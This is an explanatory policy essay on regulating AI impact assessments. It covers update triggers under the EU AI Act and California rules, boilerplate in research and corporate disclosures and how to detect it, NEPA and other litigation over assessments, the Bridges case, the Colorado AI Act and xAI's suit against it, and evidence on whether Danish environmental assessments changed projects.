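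The AI Act has separate tests for developers and deployers. A developer's change is a "substantial modification" if it was not planned in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Developers can therefore plan for routine updates in that assessment, which suits software as long as the plan is specific. Article 27 requires a deployer to update its assessment when it considers that a required element has changed, but sets no deadline or regular review. California requires a review at least every three years and an update within 45 days of a material change.

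A new purpose, a new group of people or a reduction in human review should always lead to at least a short assessment. Model updates are harder to judge because most are harmless and they may arrive every week. A deployer could keep 1,000 past cases and run each new version on them. If more than 20 outcomes changed, or the error rate for any group rose noticeably, the deployer would write a short assessment. If updates arrive weekly, each test takes two hours, and two updates a year need a short assessment of 40 hours each, the work totals 184 hours a year. A full 200-hour assessment of every update would take 10,400 hours.

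The deployer should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a series of updates that each changed 15 outcomes would all pass, even though hundreds of outcomes might be different after a year. The deployer should also replace some of the cases regularly, because the people it deals with change and a developer could tune the model to do well on a fixed set.

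Mehta and colleagues propose keeping documentation up to date by combining Reward Reports, a form on which designers state what they expect of a system, with standard performance measures and user feedback. User feedback could reveal problems that a fixed set of cases would miss, though people can't give it if they never learn that AI played a part in a decision.

Tests on past cases also can't detect changes outside the software, such as officers starting to approve scores without reading the files. Reviews on a fixed schedule would cover such changes, perhaps every year for a full assessment and every three years for a short one.

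## Preventing boilerplate

A deployer can fill in every field of an assessment with boilerplate, text so general that it reveals nothing about the deployer's system. For example, "We take fairness seriously and monitor our AI regularly" could describe either a tool that ranks disability claims or a bakery's chatbot.

### Why people write it

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, positive and negative. The organisers suggested a sentence that theoretical papers could use, saying that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined 300 of the statements and found that some authors had copied the suggested sentence without giving a reason.

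A more specific answer can be risky. The organisers told authors in one place that they would not reject a paper solely over its statement, but in another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds, so an author who had thought of a serious misuse had some reason to leave it out of the statement.

A written admission can help someone sue a company. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this discourages companies from acknowledging the limitations of their AI in reports to investors. But investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. A vague warning helps with both problems because it covers almost anything that might go wrong without admitting anything specific.

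Reviewers often let boilerplate through. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports that NeurIPS set no quality standard for the statements and gave authors little incentive to engage deeply. The shortest statements consisted of the words "Not applicable". Even careful reviewers make little difference if they can't act on a bad answer. If a benefits office can get its tool approved without testing it in Spanish, its staff have little reason to run the test or write about it.

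### When standard text is harmless

Some standard text is useful. Employers that rely on a developer's shared assessment of a hiring tool can all copy its description of the tests, and readers are better off with one description than with 1,000 paraphrases. Copying is harmful when it replaces a fact that should differ between deployers, such as which languages their applicants speak.

It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of copying has taken place. For *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) collected 13,867 statements in which computer scientists disclosed how they had used AI to prepare their papers. Ninety-five unrelated papers submitted to the ICLR conference contained the same statement, word for word, that AI had only helped to polish the text and that the researchers took full responsibility for the content.

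This statement could be true of all 95 papers, since 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mention editing. But readers can't tell whether the authors checked it against what they had done. A detection tool also flagged the statement as AI-written.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a form with standard wording and blanks. Authors would list the tasks for which they used AI and the important tasks for which they did not, and explain how they checked the results. An AI regulator could similarly write the standard sentences itself and have deployers supply only the facts.

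### What researchers have measured

Ashurst and colleagues analysed the impact statements in all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The mean length was 169 words, and authors effectively opted out in about 10% of papers. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers but only 2% for applications papers, roughly as expected if authors were answering sensibly. Authors also seemed to prefer discussing positive impacts. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, although word counts are a crude measure.

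Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements more closely and found that about 64% mentioned who might be affected, sometimes only by naming a field such as health care, and 10% gave any idea of when the effects might occur. One paper ended with the warning that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That may be true, but it would fit every other paper on reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 included 4,337 words on topics such as misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

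Company reports are a harder test, because companies can face legal action over misleading ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. The researchers also read the reports of 50 companies closely and found boilerplate in those of both large technology firms and other companies, but did not measure how much.

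*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) measured boilerplate in 9,821 annual reports from UK companies, using a language model to rate each passage on a three-level scale. Its example of the lowest level is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A passage at the middle level names an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how the harm would arise or what the company is doing about it. The paper's example of the highest level describes a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date.

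In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% of all reports reached the highest level. The 4.3% figure probably understates the number of useful reports, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. One excellent passage among three vague ones would not change a report's rating.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 incidents of AI-caused harm with the risk warnings in the US filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies revised their warnings to refer to the incident in only 1% of cases.

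Boilerplate explains only part of this gap. US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and many harms to other people never cost the company anything. But even when a company had disclosed the right type of risk, the disclosure was often just a general sentence about all of its AI.

Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a discouraging result from cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the disclosures were informative. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure. An AI law that leads every deployer to mention bias could likewise make those disclosures less informative.

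Developers of AI models often publish a model card, a short description of how they trained a model and what its limits are. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. If a law penalised blank sections but didn't require anyone to check the content, many developers would probably fill them with a generic sentence, which is harder to notice than a blank.

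Environmental statements have become much longer. In the early 1970s, most of those written by highway departments had fewer than 15 pages, and less than 2% had more than 85. The median statement from 2013 to 2017 had 445 pages of main text. Agencies now write far fewer statements, so the recent ones tend to cover larger projects. Some of the growth comes from better science and some from drafting with a lawsuit in mind. We can't tell from page counts alone how much of the added text is boilerplate.

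### What three templates drew out

A form's wording affects what people think of when they fill it in. In a classroom study by Johnson and Heidari, teams of students used a template from the Canadian government, the US Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. Each student listed the three most important issues with an imaginary chatbot before and after completing the template.

Five students who had used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their lists, and no students in the other groups did. Several who had used the American template added effects on children. Each template had specifically mentioned the issue its users added. After the exercise, some students also raised job loss, which nobody had listed beforehand, and more students than before proposed ways to reduce harm.

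Students also found problems with the templates. One complained that no question in the Canadian form had made the team think about accessibility, or about which groups the system might harm most. Canada has since added questions on accessibility. Another student, who used Microsoft's template, which relies mainly on free text, said the quality of the answers depended heavily on how reliable and creative the writers were. Others objected that yes-or-no questions hid important differences. Several found the language vague, and some did not know how anyone would review their answers.

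A drafter should therefore name the harms that matter most for a type of system, while leaving room for others. Naming harms can also create boilerplate. If every form mentions stereotyping, every assessment will contain a paragraph on it, including those for systems that only forecast electricity demand.

### How to detect boilerplate

The quickest check is to measure how much text two assessments share. Software can split each assessment into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Suppose two assessments contain 1,000 different runs each and share 600. Together they contain 1,400 different runs, so their similarity is 600 ÷ 1,400, or 43%.

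The official form may account for 500 of the shared runs, so the regulator should remove those before treating the similarity as suspicious. Each assessment then has 500 runs left, 100 of them shared, and the similarity falls to 100 ÷ 900, or 11%. The regulator should also remove text that deployers have legitimately copied from a developer's shared assessment.

This check misses boilerplate that someone has reworded. A second check is to count the share of sentences that name a number, a place, a group of people or a test. A third is to see whether a reader can tell two systems apart from their assessments. The two answers below, written for this purpose, respond to a question about who might fare worse under a tool that ranks disability claims. The first is generic:

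> As with any AI system, results may be less accurate for some groups. We are committed to fairness and have appropriate safeguards in place, including human oversight and regular monitoring.

The second is specific:

> We tested the tool on 1,000 closed claims. It ranked 12 of the 150 Spanish claims too low (8%), compared with 17 of the 850 English ones (2%). Until the Spanish figure falls below 3%, officers will read Spanish claims in order of arrival.

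An employer could use the generic answer for a hiring tool without changing a word, so a reader could not tell which system it described. If the employer copied the specific answer and replaced "claims" with "applications", the figures would be false, and an investigator could ask for the test results. Every sentence of the specific answer includes at least one number, place, particular group or test, and the generic answer includes none.

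To run this test on real assessments, a regulator could remove the names and the description of each system's purpose, then give readers two assessments at a time and ask which of two systems each one describes. A reader who guessed would get about 10 pairs out of 20 right, and would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If careful readers do no better than guessing, the assessments contain very little information about the systems.

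None of these checks can show that an answer is true or useful. "Our team in Leeds tested the tool on 4,000 claims" includes a place, a number and a test, but not the result. The checks are best used to decide which assessments a person should read first.

### When a language model writes the assessment

Ashurst and colleagues could treat the length of a statement as a rough sign of effort, because in 2020 a person normally had to write it. A language model can now produce a long, fluent assessment in minutes, so length is no longer evidence that anyone has thought about the system.

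US agencies are experimenting with AI for environmental reviews. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) describes PolicyAI, a project with $20 million in federal funding at a Department of Energy laboratory. The laboratory trains models to recognise recurring structures, wording and legal references in past environmental statements, and the models can then draft sections of new ones. A related tool flags wording from statements that courts have upheld or rejected.

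Using a model to draft environmental statements could help small agencies that have no environmental lawyers, and more consistent statements would be easier to compare. But a model that has learned what statements usually contain may reproduce their boilerplate. It might write the usual paragraphs about noise and traffic but overlook a colony of rare bats at the site.

Saren argues that an agency must still be able to trace how it got from its data to its conclusions. American courts ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences, and an agency that can't explain a model's reasoning may fail that test. Saren also sees a tension between two recent Supreme Court decisions, which makes it uncertain how judges will treat AI-drafted statements. One requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves, while the other requires them to defer substantially to agencies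 on the scope and content of environmental statements. However the courts resolve this, traceability would be a sensible rule for AI assessments. Each factual claim could cite a test file, a record or a named official, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Language models also reduce the work of reviewing. Allmendinger and colleagues used one to classify thousands of passages from company filings, and on a sample of 100 it agreed closely with a human reviewer. A regulator could use a model to look for contradictions within an assessment. For example, an office might write that officers read every file in full, but also report that each officer decides 300 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds per claim.

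People still need to check the results. In a validation sample, Jaworski and Sutton's model labelled 40 passages as descriptions of harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 labels were wrong. Deployers can also run the same software before they file and edit out the contradictions without changing how their officers work. The regulator should therefore compare some assessments with outside records, such as logs of how long officers kept each file open.

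### Comparing the remedies

Organisations have tried versions of all five of the main remedies, though seldom in a way that shows how much they reduce boilerplate.

| Remedy | Who has tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer questions | NeurIPS, which replaced its statement with a checklist in 2021 | People may overlook harms that the form leaves out |
| Required numbers | US mine operators, which must disclose safety records in financial filings | A deployer may choose a flattering test |
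| Named alternatives | US agencies, in environmental statements | A deployer may choose alternatives that nobody would want |
| Outside comment | US agencies and machine-learning conferences | Small projects may attract no comments |
| Return of weak filings | The US Environmental Protection Agency, until 2018 | Returns cause delay, and reviewers need clear grounds |

The evidence is strongest for requiring disclosures to include numbers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records. They also cite a case in which an independent audit published gaps in AI systems' error rates between different groups, and the developers then narrowed those gaps. Neither study measured boilerplate, but both suggest that people act on published figures.

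*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) offers some evidence for shorter forms. It describes a trial of an impact template with 15 researchers in industry. Eight were neutral or negative about using it again, mainly because it was too long or did not suit their field. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question about whether authors discussed negative impacts. It is harder to judge because the discussion can appear anywhere in the paper, so researchers have more trouble finding and comparing the answers.

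Outside comment works best when commenters have a specific task. Under the ICML conference's review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), reviewers must suggest improvements if authors have not adequately addressed their work's societal impact. Under the guidance, reviewers should also reward authors for being open about possible harm, which may make authors less afraid to admit it.

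Returning weak filings has a longer history. The Environmental Protection Agency used to grade other agencies' draft environmental impact statements, and an agency whose draft received the lowest grade for adequacy was supposed to revise it and invite comments again. For AI, returning weak filings might add little work. Suppose a regulator receives 409 short assessments that took 100 hours each, as in the earlier three-tier example. Checking each one for 20 minutes would take the regulator about 136 hours. If it returned a quarter of them and each correction took eight hours, deployers would spend about 816 more hours, or 2% of the time they spent on the original assessments.

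A reviewer who rejects an assessment should have to name the missing fact, such as the error rate for Spanish claims. A deployer that hears only that its assessment is "insufficient" will probably send back a longer version of the same text. "We have not tested this, and will do so by June" should be an acceptable answer when the untested risk is small. If regulators punish that answer more severely than a vague one, deployers will give vague answers. When the risk is serious, the deployer should have to run the test before it uses the system.

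## Deciding who can sue and what courts review

A regulator can return a weak assessment only if it has the staff and the will to do so. US environmental law adds another check by letting people whom a federal project would harm ask a judge to overturn the approval because the agency's review was inadequate. NEPA has no provision for such suits, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful federal decisions.

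The prospect of a lawsuit makes officials take an assessment more seriously, but it also leads them to write it with a judge in mind. Anyone designing an AI duty has to decide how much writing for judges to accept in order to have officials take assessments more seriously.

### How lawsuits change assessments

Soon after NEPA became law, the Atomic Energy Commission told its licensing boards that they could ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them. A federal appeals court rejected this in 1971 (*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*), writing that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that by March 1973 opponents of federal projects had filed 363 suits and courts had issued 51 injunctions.

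Officials responded to the risk of lawsuits by putting more effort into their environmental impact statements. Bennon and Wilson cite an early study in which Army Corps of Engineers staff put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into others. Districts that had already faced a NEPA suit also put more effort than average into their statements.

Some of that effort went into defensive drafting, which lawyers call "litigation proofing". Courts usually accept an agency's scientific conclusions but have been much less forgiving when a statement leaves out an impact or an alternative. Opponents therefore look for omissions, and agencies study everything they can think of. In 2025 Judge Karen Henderson complained that agencies spend years writing thousands of pages to stave off lawsuits, according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time?* by Thomas, Howe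 and colleagues (2026), who are lawyers for industry.

Fear of a lawsuit can also put a project in the wrong tier. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson describe, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether to write a full statement. Officials might then study a harmless project with a determined opponent more closely than a harmful one that nobody has noticed.

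*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) offers some evidence that careful work prevents suits. The Federal Highway Administration takes a median of 6.9 years to complete a full statement and faces about a third as many suits as its share of statements would predict. The Forest Service takes 2.9 years and faces 40% more than its share. But the comparison covers only eight agencies and is not statistically significant. The Forest Service may instead face more suits because logging attracts more committed opponents than roads do.

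### How often opponents sue, and who wins

Ruple and Race counted 1,499 NEPA suits from 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year. GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) reports an average of 129 suits a year from 2001 to 2008, and 94 suits in 2011. Of the outcomes Ruple and Race examined, the government won 63%, lost 19%, and settled most of the rest.

The next table shows how agencies fared from 2005 to 2013 when a court ruled on a particular kind of review.

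| Review in dispute | Rulings | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 66 | 68% |
| EA | 231 | 62% |
| EIS | 312 | 58% |
| Supplement to an EIS | 67 | 52% |

Agencies seem to win less often in court when defending bigger documents, perhaps because opponents bring their strongest cases against the biggest projects. The differences may also be due to chance, since Ruple and Race could not test them for significance. Win rates vary more between agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration won 74% of the time, the Forest Service 55% and the National Park Service 51%. The Forest Service faced 35% of all the suits.

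The judge can also affect the outcome. Adelman and Glicksman studied 15 years of cases and found that judges' political affiliation had the most influence when NEPA's goals conflicted with the politics of the administration in power. Plaintiffs were about twice as likely to win in a trial court under President George W. Bush as under President Obama. An agency that can't predict how strict its judge will be has another reason to write defensively.

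A larger and more recent collection, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, covers more than 1,400 cases. In 26% of the rulings, the court found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to revise or redo its analysis. The median project spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years there. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) gives the study a mixed review and argues that its conclusions go beyond what its methods can support.

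The National Association of Manufacturers' *NEPA Case Pile-Up Shows Need for Reform* reports that the Institute's earlier study covered only appeals, and that agencies won about 80% of them. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* points out that appeals are the second stage of litigation, so a count of them misses disputes that ended in the trial court.

### Why two litigation rates support different conclusions

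Ruple and Race estimate that agencies make about 51,000 NEPA decisions a year and that opponents sue over roughly one in 450. They conclude that litigation is not unduly burdensome. The low overall rate is compatible with Bennon and Wilson's finding that, among 355 large transport and energy projects that had completed a full statement, 28% faced a lawsuit before construction.

| Measure | Period | Rate |
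|---|---|---|
| Suits as a share of all NEPA decisions | 2001–2013 | 0.22% |
| Final statements that led to a ruling on their adequacy | 2001–2013 | 16.1% |
| Final statements that a court found inadequate | 2005–2013 | 6.9% |
| Large transport and energy projects that faced a suit | 2010–2018 | 28% |

About 95% of the decisions in the first row are categorical exclusions, many of them for minor tasks that nobody would think to challenge. If agencies excluded another 50,000 such tasks, the rate would fall by half even though the number of lawsuits stayed the same. The total is also a rough estimate, because there is no central record of exclusions or EAs.

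The 28% figure also has limits. About one in nine of those projects faced suits with no NEPA claim, and energy projects raise the average. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects in Bennon and Wilson's data. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, which covers 2009 to 2023, found suits against nearly a third of larger solar projects with a full statement, so the rate depends heavily on which years and projects are counted.

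Suppose an AI law covers 10,000 deployments, 100 of which need a full assessment, and opponents sue over 25 of those and 5 of the others. That is a lawsuit over 0.3% of all deployments, but over 25% of those needing a full assessment. Legislators who worry about overloading the courts need only the total, 30 cases. The 25% rate is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to build a high-risk system. Neither rate shows whether the suits were justified, or how many organisations dropped or changed a project for fear of being sued.

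### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile oil railway in Utah. The federal board that approved the line had written a 600-page statement with 3,000 pages of supporting analysis, but an appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not studied the extra drilling and refining in detail.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025. It let agencies leave out the effects of separate projects and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail to include and which alternatives to study. Agencies' choices need only "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". Even a judge who finds a flaw should not automatically cancel the approval. Only five justices joined this reasoning. According to the law firm Fredrikson, Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion said the result followed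 from existing precedent.

Lower courts have mostly followed the *Seven County* majority. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a Ninth Circuit ruling that an agency doesn't have to "compose the Aeneid" to explain itself. The Eighth Circuit held that deference has "even greater force" for environmental assessments because they are supposed to be concise. By March 2026, courts had cancelled only three agency actions since *Seven County*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026).

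Agencies can still lose in court if they leave out something obvious. The Forest Service concluded that two logging projects would not significantly affect grizzly bears without working out exactly where it would build dozens of miles of roads. Judges ruled against it in both cases.

If judges stop asking for more detail, agencies should have less reason to pad their statements. It is too early to tell whether they will write shorter ones, because reviews that began after the ruling take time to finish and reach a court. Melissa Hornbein, an environmental lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that agencies were instead treating NEPA as meaningless. The permitting law of December 2026 may change things again, since its critics expected it to narrow access to the courts.

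### A British court reviews an AI assessment

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had written a data protection impact assessment, which a lower court found adequate, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

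The assessment assumed that the cameras did not infringe people's right to private life. The court held that they did, because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Because of this error, the assessment did not properly evaluate the risks or explain how the force would deal with them.

The court also found that the force had breached a separate equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges understood the supplier's commercial reasons for keeping its training data secret, but held that these did not excuse the police from checking.

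Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but the court did not ban the technology, and South Wales Police later resumed using it. Before it did, the force and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory test newer software, which produced the kind of evidence the original assessment had needed. The results, published in 2023, showed no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at the recommended setting, but more false matches for Black people at some looser settings.

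Bridges had seen the police van, but benefits claimants usually have no similar sign that a tool has scored them. A right to sue is therefore of little use without a disclosure duty.

### What a court should review

The table applies four possible standards to the office that uses AI to rank disability claims. Suppose the office has written an assessment but never tested the tool on claims in Spanish.

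| The court asks whether | Likely result for the office | Likely effect on assessments |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment exists | It wins | Boilerplate |
| Every required field has a true and specific answer | It loses if the form asks for error rates by language | Short, factual answers |
| The office reasonably considered every important effect | It may lose, depending on the judge | Long documents that anticipate every objection |
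| Using the tool was the right decision | Nobody can say in advance | Caution, and expensive expert witnesses |

The second standard suits ordinary deployments best. Under NEPA, opponents can allege many omissions because nobody can list every environmental effect of a highway. An AI law can limit these claims by listing the fields it requires. A serious harm may still fall outside those fields, so for full assessments a court could also ask whether the deployer ignored an obvious and serious risk, or relied on a false premise as South Wales Police did. The court would defer to the deployer on matters of detail.

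### Who should be able to sue

If only a regulator can enforce the duty, deployers deal with one body that can apply the rules consistently and settle small mistakes without a trial. But the regulator may lack money or interest, and nobody else can act if it does nothing. New York's enforcement of its hiring law shows that little may happen when an agency waits for complaints.

Private suits avoid this dependence, but they let plaintiffs choose targets for reasons other than harm. A competitor might sue to delay a rival's product. Banning suits by organisations would be too restrictive, because few individuals lose enough to justify paying a lawyer. Environmental and other non-profit groups took part in 75% of the judgments in the Breakthrough Institute's data.

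A compromise would let affected people and groups complain to the regulator, and sue the deployer only if the regulator did not deal with the complaint within 90 days. They would have to identify the field they thought was missing or false. If a quarter of the 36 full assessments in the earlier three-tier example ended in court, judges would hear only nine cases.

The law also needs a time limit for lawsuits. Opponents of American projects have six years to sue but typically do so within six months of the approval, so a shorter limit would block few of these suits. For AI, the period should start when the deployer publishes the assessment and start again after a major update. Otherwise a deployer could escape review by publishing nothing until the deadline had passed.

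### Correcting an assessment or halting the system

A court order that halts a project can itself cause harm. In 2013 an environmental group sued over the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of Californian forest. In 2017 a court found that the agency had not adequately examined the effects on the northern spotted owl, and stopped the work. The court lifted the order in 2018 after the agency supplied more information, but an appeal lasted until 2019. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, the largest fire in the state's history burned the whole site. The Breakthrough Institute, which uses the case to argue for reform, accepts that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed.

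Courts can also leave a project running while the agency corrects its mistake. In 2023 a judge did this for the Thacker Pass lithium mine in Nevada because the government seemed likely to approve the mine again after fixing a legal defect.

The milder remedy is more attractive for AI because an office can change or switch off its software at any time, whereas a court that lets construction of a dam continue may be too late to protect the valley. In the earlier benefits example, leaving the tool on during a three-month correction would mean about 500 extra wrong refusals. Switching it off would push waits from 12 weeks back towards 30, and about 50,000 people would apply in that time.

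A judge could avoid both results by ordering officers to read every file that the tool ranks low until the office finishes its tests. A full halt makes more sense when an error could cause lasting harm, such as separating a child from a parent, or when a deployer has ignored an earlier order. A deployer that never wrote an assessment should also have to stop until it writes one, because otherwise it would lose nothing by waiting to be caught.

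### Suing to remove the duty: Colorado

Companies can also challenge the law itself. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. Its effective date was postponed to 30 June 2026.

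Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the Act on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's argument that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the Act violated the First Amendment by controlling and compelling speech. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI also argued that the Act burdened business in other states and that its key terms were too vague.

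The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

Defenders of Colorado's law have good replies to parts of the challenge. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has let states require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. An error rate seems to fit that description better than an opinion about what is fair. xAI also lost the first round of a similar case when a judge refused to block California's law on disclosing training data, and the company appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On equal protection, defenders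 can point out that US employment law has covered unintentional discrimination since 1971. The exemption for diversity is harder to defend, but a court could strike it and leave the rest of the law in place.

Some assessment duties are vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept in place an order blocking a California rule that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content (*NetChoice v. Bonta*). It held that the state was compelling companies to give opinions on controversial speech. The court said a duty to report other kinds of risk might be lawful.

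A drafter can reduce the danger by asking private deployers for test results, numbers of people and safeguards, and by writing each clause to stand even if a court strikes down another. But a purely factual form would leave out the deployer's reasons for going ahead. The objection matters much less for public agencies, since a state can tell its own departments what to write.

No court decided whether Colorado's Act was constitutional. In late April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Only Weiser could enforce the Act, so his agreement was enough to stop enforcement. If consumers could also have sued, the companies could not have settled the matter with him alone.

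On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but it wasn't the only cause. Polis's working group had proposed a narrower law on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Earlier reform attempts had failed in two regular sessions and a special one. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the Act had become a prime target for the Trump administration and Polis had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

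The new law drops the annual assessment. When automated technology materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan, the deployer must tell the person beforehand. If the decision is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to explain the outcome and the technology's role. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins.

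These rights give a rejected applicant something to use, unlike an assessment that is only kept on file. But an individual explanation can't show that a tool makes four times as many errors on Spanish claims as on English ones, because nobody has to compare the two. The new duty can also take more time than an assessment, which needs perhaps 200 hours. If each explanation takes 15 minutes, an employer that rejects 20 people needs five hours, but one that rejects 20,000 needs 5,000 hours unless it automates the work.

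SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but when enforcement will begin is uncertain. According to LawFuel, the suspension of enforcement also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in force in early October. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too, although EPIC thinks the new law may have removed the basis for some or all of the original claims.

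Weiser has said that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future decisions, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Consumer groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage. Weiser leaves office in January 2027, so a new attorney general will decide how to use this enforcement discretion.

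## Checking whether environmental assessments changed decisions

A court can make an agency rewrite an environmental assessment, but the agency may then approve the same project again. Whether the duty to assess is worth its cost depends largely on whether it changes projects. GAO concluded in 2014 that information about the benefits of US environmental reviews was largely qualitative and that agencies did not routinely track the costs.

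### Why the effect is hard to measure

Approval rates are very weak evidence of whether assessments changed decisions. Suppose 100 farmers plan to expand. Five give up when they learn about the assessment, 40 shrink or move their plans before applying, and the authority refuses two of the other 55. It has approved 93 of 95 applications, or 98%, although the duty stopped or changed 47 of the 100 plans. The approval rate would also be 98% if all 100 farmers had applied with their original plans and the authority had refused two.

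Researchers also have to guess what would have happened without the duty. GAO found it hard to separate the effects of NEPA from those of other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act. Danish officials described the same difficulty with factories, which already needed strict pollution permits. Aalborg University researchers interviewed them for *Udbyttet af VVM* (Christensen, Elsborg and colleagues, 2003), an evaluation of environmental assessment for Denmark's environment ministry.

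The written record can also be misleading, because it can omit most of the changes made to projects before the application. Christensen and colleagues read the files on 36 full assessments and found such changes in only five projects. When they telephoned applicants and consultants, they heard of such changes in 17 of 33 cases.

Asking people whether assessments changed decisions has its own bias, because those who run assessments tend to think well of them. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the research, including Dutch and British surveys, and found that practitioners consistently regard the process as valuable. *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process* (Jones, Wood and Dipper) studied 40 British cases and found mixed performance, yet the "overwhelming response" was that assessment had been of benefit.

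Officials and applicants also differ on who suggested the changes. Danish county officials interviewed about full assessments saw themselves as the main source of ideas for changing projects. Applicants and their consultants, interviewed about screening, credited the county with only about 7 of the 31 suggestions made after an application. Both groups may be right, since they were describing different cases, but a survey of officials alone would probably overstate their influence.

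### What Danish developers changed

Christensen and colleagues interviewed applicants or consultants about 98 screenings by Danish counties, 55 for livestock farms and 43 for other projects. The project had changed in 44 cases (45%). About a quarter of all the projects changed before the application and about a quarter afterwards, including a few that changed both times.

Most of the changes were small. Farmers kept fewer animals, moved a building or spread manure on different fields, while other developers reduced noise or chose different technology. The benefit applicants mentioned most often was avoiding a full assessment. Developers' accounts are better evidence than praise from officials, because developers who dislike the duty have little reason to exaggerate its influence.

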